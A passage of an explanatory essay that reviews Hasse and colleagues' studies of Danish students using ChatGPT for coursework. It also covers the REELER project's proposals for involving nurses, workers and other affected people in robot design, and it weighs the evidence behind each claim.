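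The researchers propose that students need "Relational Socratic Ignorance." In Plato's account of his trial, Socrates says he is wiser than others only because he does not think he knows what he does not. Hasse and colleagues add that ignorance is always relative to something. Socrates, for example, did not know what made an Athenian nobleman virtuous. Similarly, what a student does not know about education depends on whether she asks as an anthropologist or as an economist. A student who is aware of this can ask a chatbot better questions and judge whether the answers are useful in her field. Teachers have to help by spelling out standards they may take for granted.

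The workshops illustrate this idea but do not test it. The group started with the concept of Socratic ignorance and did not compare students who were taught it with students who were not. Aarhus University's project description, *Socratic Ignorance in Working with Generative AI Chatbots*, lists four ways to assess what students learn: the quality of their prompts, their critical analysis of the output, a reflection essay and follow-up interviews. Hasse and colleagues report no scores for any of these, so we can't tell whether Thulla learned more than Lydia.

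She may even have learned less. The researchers concede that repeatedly pressing ChatGPT about *dannelse* can keep a student from asking questions that lead deeper into the subject, which here was educational anthropology. The participants had brought *dannelse* with them largely from teacher training. Preceding learning can thus protect a student from a bland answer but also keep her from learning something new.

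The three-page text also influenced people, since those who read it before prompting ChatGPT used it to write their prompts. Hasse and colleagues count this as relevant guidance because they, as teachers of the subject, had chosen the text. That is reasonable on a course, but it means they judged ChatGPT's answers by their own frame.

They go further and claim that ChatGPT cannot, as of 2025, create a relevant professional frame by itself. They think teachers would still be needed even with more Danish training material, because each subject has its own concepts and standards. Two workshops with GPT-3.5 cannot support a claim about later models. A student can now give a chatbot the course description and readings along with the question, and may well get an answer closer to what the teachers want. But a student who thinks of doing this already knows that the answer depends on the course,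 which is what the researchers hope to teach.

They also conclude that ChatGPT cannot take over the teacher's role because it cannot recognise its own ignorance. They did not compare the chatbot with a teacher, so this conclusion comes from their theory of learning rather than from the workshops.

### Reading and writing to save time

When students chose their own tasks, they used chatbots mostly to get through the reading. *Skrivning, læsning, tekst og refleksiv tænkning med generativ AI* ("Writing, Reading, Text and Reflective Thinking with Generative AI"; Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse, 2025) combined the workshop material with a study of first-year students on the same programme in 2023–24. The researchers observed the students' work during the year and interviewed two groups of six, one in September and one in June. Nine students sent them extracts from their chat histories.

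Many of the students used ChatPDF, a program that summarises an uploaded text and suggests three questions about it, for set readings such as Michel Foucault's essay *The Subject and Power*. Several were not used to academic English, and a short Danish summary helped them get started. But they noticed that the program's questions differed from their teachers' reading questions. One student, Susanne, said they could look up the answers to the chatbot's questions in the text, whereas the teachers asked them to notice how an author used a concept. A doctoral student who taught on the course had tried writing reading questions with ChatGPT and found it bad at this, because its questions did not match what she wanted students to get out of the text.

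Other uses were closer to research. One student asked ChatGPT for the English name of Judith Butler's theory of performance, learned that it was "performativity", and then asked who had written about language and performativity. The student recognised two of the names and went back to the course readings to find them. The library's databases could have served the same purpose, but the student did not know how to use them.

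Bruun and colleagues worry most about students who use chatbots to save time. When they were busy, some students had a chatbot summarise the texts and filed the summaries with their own notes. The researchers argue that writing notes is a way of thinking, so a student who copies a summary misses the work that leads to understanding. They base this argument on the philosopher John Dewey and on research about storing information with tools such as Google and Wikipedia, and did not test what students understood with and without a summary. Their interviews suggest that a summary can replace the reading or encourage a student to start it, but the researchers cannot say which is more common.

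The twelve students came from a year group of about 60, all of whom were invited. Bruun and colleagues describe them as active, engaged and not representative. The interviewers were the students' own teachers, and the university did not yet allow chatbots in exam papers. The researchers promised to change the students' names and did not ask about cheating, but some students may still have played down how much they used chatbots. Teachers face the same uncertainty when they mark essays, because they can no longer take a well-written text as evidence that the student understands it. Bruun and colleagues therefore want universities to bring back oral exams alongside written work.

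## How does Hasse want robots to be designed, and who should have a say?

Silbot's Danish instructors spent years making up for choices that engineers in South Korea had made without them. Hasse wants robot makers to learn about people like these instructors early enough to change the machine. She developed her proposals in the REELER project (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics), which ran from January 2017 to December 2019. Her group at Aarhus worked with ethicists at De Montfort University in Britain, innovation economists at the University of Hohenheim in Germany and the Italian technology company Ab.Acus.

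### Eleven kinds of robot

The team studied 11 types of robot in 13 European countries and held 160 interviews, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the final report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. *Responsible Ethical Learning in Robotics*, REELER's slides from the closing conference, lists 177 interviews and 139 coded transcripts. Neither document gives a reason for the different interview counts.

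*The multi-variation approach* (Hasse, 2019) describes how the team built a case, using an invented example because the researchers had signed strict non-disclosure agreements with the companies. In the example, a Spanish laboratory is developing a bricklaying robot called Ti. The researchers visit the laboratory and its partners abroad, who supply parts such as the mobile base or the guidance system. They talk to the local bricklayers whom the engineers have invited to test the machine. Then they look for people outside the project, such as teachers of construction workers, trade unions and bricklayers from countries with other working traditions. One case could take six or seven visits and include 12 to 25 interviewees.

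The team then compared the cases. Hasse reasons that a pattern found across such different robots and places is unlikely to be a local accident. To include such a range, the researchers gave up the long stays that anthropologists usually rely on.

Robot makers tended to present their machines as more finished than they were. Public videos showed robots working side by side with people, but the researchers found them far from working smoothly with anyone. Designers also built in assumptions about who would use the robot and where. Some took a typical male hand as the standard for operating a bricklaying robot. Others thought their robot would work anywhere, but it suited only places much like the one where they had designed it.

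The team's main finding, set out in the joint publication *Perspectives on Robots*, was a "clear gap" between the people who fund and develop robots and the people expected to use them. The variety of cases makes the finding more credible, but the project's stated purpose was to identify such gaps, so the researchers were likely to notice them. The non-disclosure agreements also prevent outsiders from checking the finding by studying the same robots.

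### Who belongs in the design process?

REELER calls its answer the Human Proximity Model. "Human proximity" means how closely a robot's development matches needs and values that someone has researched. REELER's *Policy Recommendations for Responsible Robotics*, a December 2019 slide deck, divides the people around a robot into several groups.

Three of the groups form an "inner circle". Developers are the engineers, computer scientists and industrial designers. Facilitators fund, regulate or market the robot. Application experts know the trade in which people will use the robot. They are often the buyers, such as the dairy owner who wants a milking robot.

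The people outside the circle include end-users, who operate the robot or interact with it. Directly affected stakeholders do not use it but have to work with and around it. Distantly affected stakeholders may never see it, but it can still change their lives. Spokespersons, such as a manager or a municipality, draw on their own experience to speak for these people.

User-centred design, in which designers study the people who will use a product and test it with them, normally concentrates on the end-user. Sergeeva (2025), in *Robots in our Midst*, gives an example of what this can miss. A surgeon using the Da Vinci robot sits at a console away from the patient and moves the robot's arms with joysticks. Surgeons liked the improved view and the freedom from back pain, and one compared the work to a video game, so a designer who asked only surgeons would have heard mostly about the benefits.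 But the surgeon could no longer oversee the team or step in at the table. The scrub nurse had to monitor the robot, keep its arms clear of other equipment and learn surgical skills to make up for the surgeon's absence.

A robotic exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps a patient stand or walk, shows how the model works. In CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life*, Hasse says designers tended to overlook what robots mean for nurses, who may have to strap such a frame onto the patient. The model gives designers different questions for each person:

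| Person | Place in the model | What designers would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who wears the frame | End-user | Does it fit and feel safe, and what do you want to do with it? |
| Nurse who straps it on | Directly affected | How long does this take, can you do it alone, and what has to wait meanwhile? |
| Physiotherapist or helper whose job may go | Distantly affected | What do you do for patients that the robot would not, and what happens to you if the clinic buys it? |
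| Hospital manager | Spokesperson | How do you know what patients and nurses want? |

The nurse's answers could lead to a better strap. At REELER's policy event, the European Federation of Nurses Associations welcomed robots that reduce nurses' workload, provided that nurses help design them. It expected robots to take over mostly indirect tasks, which make up 65.9% of nursing tasks according to its slides. But an exoskeleton that a nurse must fit by hand adds a task at the bedside.

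The helper's answers are harder to act on because a clinic may want the robot in order to save the helper's wages, and no change to the frame will settle that conflict. Designers can use the model to identify whom to ask, but it doesn't include a way to weigh the answers.

REELER's economists examined the wider problem with a computer simulation of workers and firms. They assumed that robots raise productivity and reduce the demand for labour. In the simulation, a tax on robots reduced job losses when workers were plentiful but prolonged the labour shortage when they were scarce. The helper's prospects therefore depend partly on the labour market and on government policy, which an engineer cannot change.

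### Why asking beforehand is not enough

Hasse titled a 2015 chapter "Multistable Roboethics". The philosopher Don Ihde uses "multistability" to mean that the same object takes on different meanings as people use it in different times and places. In her 2019 article, Hasse applies the idea to robots and notes that the ethical issues change when robots move from factories, where they often work in cages, into people's homes.

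One reason not to treat ethics as settled before a robot is in use is that a committee reviewing it in advance can judge only the uses its members imagine. For example, nobody could have learned from the machine alone that Silbot would be an unnecessary expense in Helsinki but would be used in a weekly class in Aarhus.

The idea complicates REELER's own advice, which stresses consulting people early in development, because nurses who have never worked with an exoskeleton have to imagine it too. Asking them early can still catch some mistakes, such as controls that fit only large hands. To find the rest, designers would have to come back once people were using the robot, with enough money left to change it.

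### Four ways to bring people together

REELER's main policy proposal is a new profession, the alignment expert. "Alignment" here means bringing robot makers and affected people together, whereas in AI safety it usually means getting an AI system to follow human intentions. Alignment experts would have a background in the social sciences or humanities and know some robotics, ethics and business economics. They would study both groups first-hand and tell each what the other needs or can do. They could also speak for people who never meet the robot, such as the helper. This should give the design team a wider idea of whom its robot affects.

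A mini-public is a meeting at which citizens learn about a political question and discuss it. REELER's *Mini-publics* describes a procedure in which organisers gather people affected by robots, and experts present the arguments for and against robots in a field such as health care. The participants then discuss the arguments and suggest improvements. Robot developers and decision-makers attend, so they hear the suggestions directly.

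REELER held three of these meetings and found it hard to recruit citizens. Only about two dozen people came to the first, on health care, in Cambridge in 2017. More than 100 attended the second, on work, in Copenhagen in 2018, but experts were much easier to attract than workers, some of whom came only after special invitations. About 30 took part in the third, on agriculture, in Hohenheim in 2019, to which the organisers had invited international students of agriculture. REELER had no money to pay participants, which makes it harder for a shop-floor worker to take a day off.

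The team called all three meetings a success because participants said they had learned something, and in Cambridge both citizens and robot makers changed their minds. Two dozen volunteers or a group of agriculture students cannot represent the public, although Hasse says that mini-publics "explore and simulate general public opinion". The meetings are better evidence that citizens and robot makers can learn from each other.

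In sociodrama and the related social drama, roboticists act out scenes from the user's side, for instance as an old person in a care home, and discover problems they had not considered. REELER reports good results but acknowledges that these methods have limitations and are not "easily-accessible tools". Hasse's theory of learning suggests a further limitation. A healthy 35-year-old engineer who plays a care-home resident still draws on what an engineer has learned, so the exercise can help prepare for a conversation with residents but can't replace it.

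BuildBot is a board game in which players go through a simulated design process based on the project's interviews. Brickster is an online game, similar to a text adventure, in which the player makes decisions about a product and sees how they affect the technical options and the stakeholders' opinions. Both games are meant to make developers more aware of other people's views, and both can be played without any affected people taking part.

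### Who would pay, and who would have to listen?

Ljungblad and Gamboa (2024), in *Critical Perspectives in Human-Robot Interaction Design*, warn that even participatory design, in which future users help make design decisions, can produce a robot those users reject. People may give polite answers to please the researcher. The robot can also "steal the show", so that researchers who bring a feeding robot to an interview may collect reactions to the device and learn little about what makes a meal pleasant. When designers break care down into well-defined technical problems, they also risk making the care mechanical.

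Ljungblad and Gamboa therefore want researchers to question whether a robot is needed at all. They also note that much research still leaves out people other than the primary users, which supports REELER's wider list. But an alignment expert who joins an exoskeleton project arrives after someone has decided to build the device. To take every answer seriously, the expert must be free to report that patients would rather have another physiotherapist.

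That freedom depends on who pays the expert. An expert employed by a robot company would find it hard to tell the company to drop its product. A public funder could offer more independence while the grant lasted. A union or patients' group might also pay, but the expert would then be more of an advocate than a go-between. REELER describes the expert's training and tasks but names no employer and gives the expert no power to delay a design. Its accounts of the new profession also don't name anyone who has taken such a job.

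Publicly funded projects are still under pressure to help sell robots. Smith reports in *Paranoid about androids* that the European Commission's €3 million Robotics4EU project set out in 2021 to boost the adoption of robots by collecting citizens' views on the non-technical barriers to using more of them. Given that aim, citizens who did not want a robot were a barrier to overcome.

The European Union's wider robotics policy has drawn similar criticism. In *From EU Robotics and AI Governance to HRI Research* (2023), de Pagter finds that the EU's plans for ethical robots are mostly top-down and rest on general principles. Critics cited there call such ethics "toothless" or accuse it of "ethics washing", which makes harmful technology look responsible. REELER avoids much of this vagueness because it asks questions with definite answers, such as how long a nurse needs to fasten a strap.

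De Pagter reports another objection, which is harder for REELER to meet. Some critics argue that ethics has turned public disputes about technology into a subject for specialists. Alignment experts could have the same effect if companies consulted them instead of nurses and helpers. Mini-publics would partly guard against this, since they let citizens speak for themselves. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) similarly explore citizen juries on AI as an alternative to expert-led ethics.

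### Ethicists in the laboratory and a roadmap from Dagstuhl

Embedded ethics is an existing practice close to the role of the alignment expert. Ethicists, social scientists and legal scholars join a technical project and work on its ethical, social and legal problems as they arise. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes more than four years of this work at the Technical University of Munich, where engineers were developing a humanoid service robot to care for older people. The Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation, a public research institute, funded the work, so the ethicists did not depend on a robot company for their wages.

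An embedded researcher has years to win the engineers' trust, but may see little of the nurses if they spend most of the week with engineers. Because an alignment expert would move between the laboratory and the places where people meet the robot, they may arrive too late to influence a decision.

Breuer and colleagues also review what happened to earlier embedded researchers. Some felt treated as a service and pressured to produce paperwork for grants and help sell the technology. One group avoided raising problems openly for fear of harming its own research. Alignment experts could face the same difficulties, especially if the robot makers employed them.

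A 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, led to a paper with a different approach. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among existing institutions. Universities should teach future engineers to study stakeholders' needs and consider alternatives to a robot. Companies should assess risks, train users and be open about what their products can and cannot do. That openness would address the exaggeration REELER found. Governments should make and enforce rules.

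The roadmap cites REELER as an earlier project and also looks beyond users, to whole societies, animals and the environment. It goes further than REELER on conflicts of interest, arguing that a robot with broad effects should behave in ways that everyone affected has sufficient reason to accept, even those whose interests lose out. By that standard, the exoskeleton's makers or buyers would owe the helper a justification, though the roadmap cannot force them to give one. Its contributors are researchers, mostly from the Global North, who acknowledge that this may skew their view.

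### Has any of this changed a robot?

REELER originally promised to suggest "radical changes in current robot design procedures", according to its project description on CORDIS. Its final report makes the more modest claim that the project raised awareness of robotics' social side. Hasse's best example of uptake is a major German technology firm that adopted social drama, but the article that mentions it doesn't name the firm or any product that changed as a result. CORDIS's *Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics* also lists a working paper by Nadine Bender on a social drama experiment in an industrial robot company's research department, so at least one company was willing to try the method.

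The evidence for embedded research is thin too. Breuer and colleagues note "a certain silence in the literature" about its effects, especially on the technology itself. They studied how working relationships developed, not whether the robot improved.

Some changes may have gone unreported, since companies rarely publish their design decisions and REELER's agreements kept its cases confidential. A manufacturer could still run a fair test by letting nurses and patients try an exoskeleton before and after revising it with an alignment expert's help, measuring each time how long it takes to put on and how often patients choose to wear it. To learn whether the expert made the difference, a second team would have to revise the same exoskeleton after ordinary user testing.
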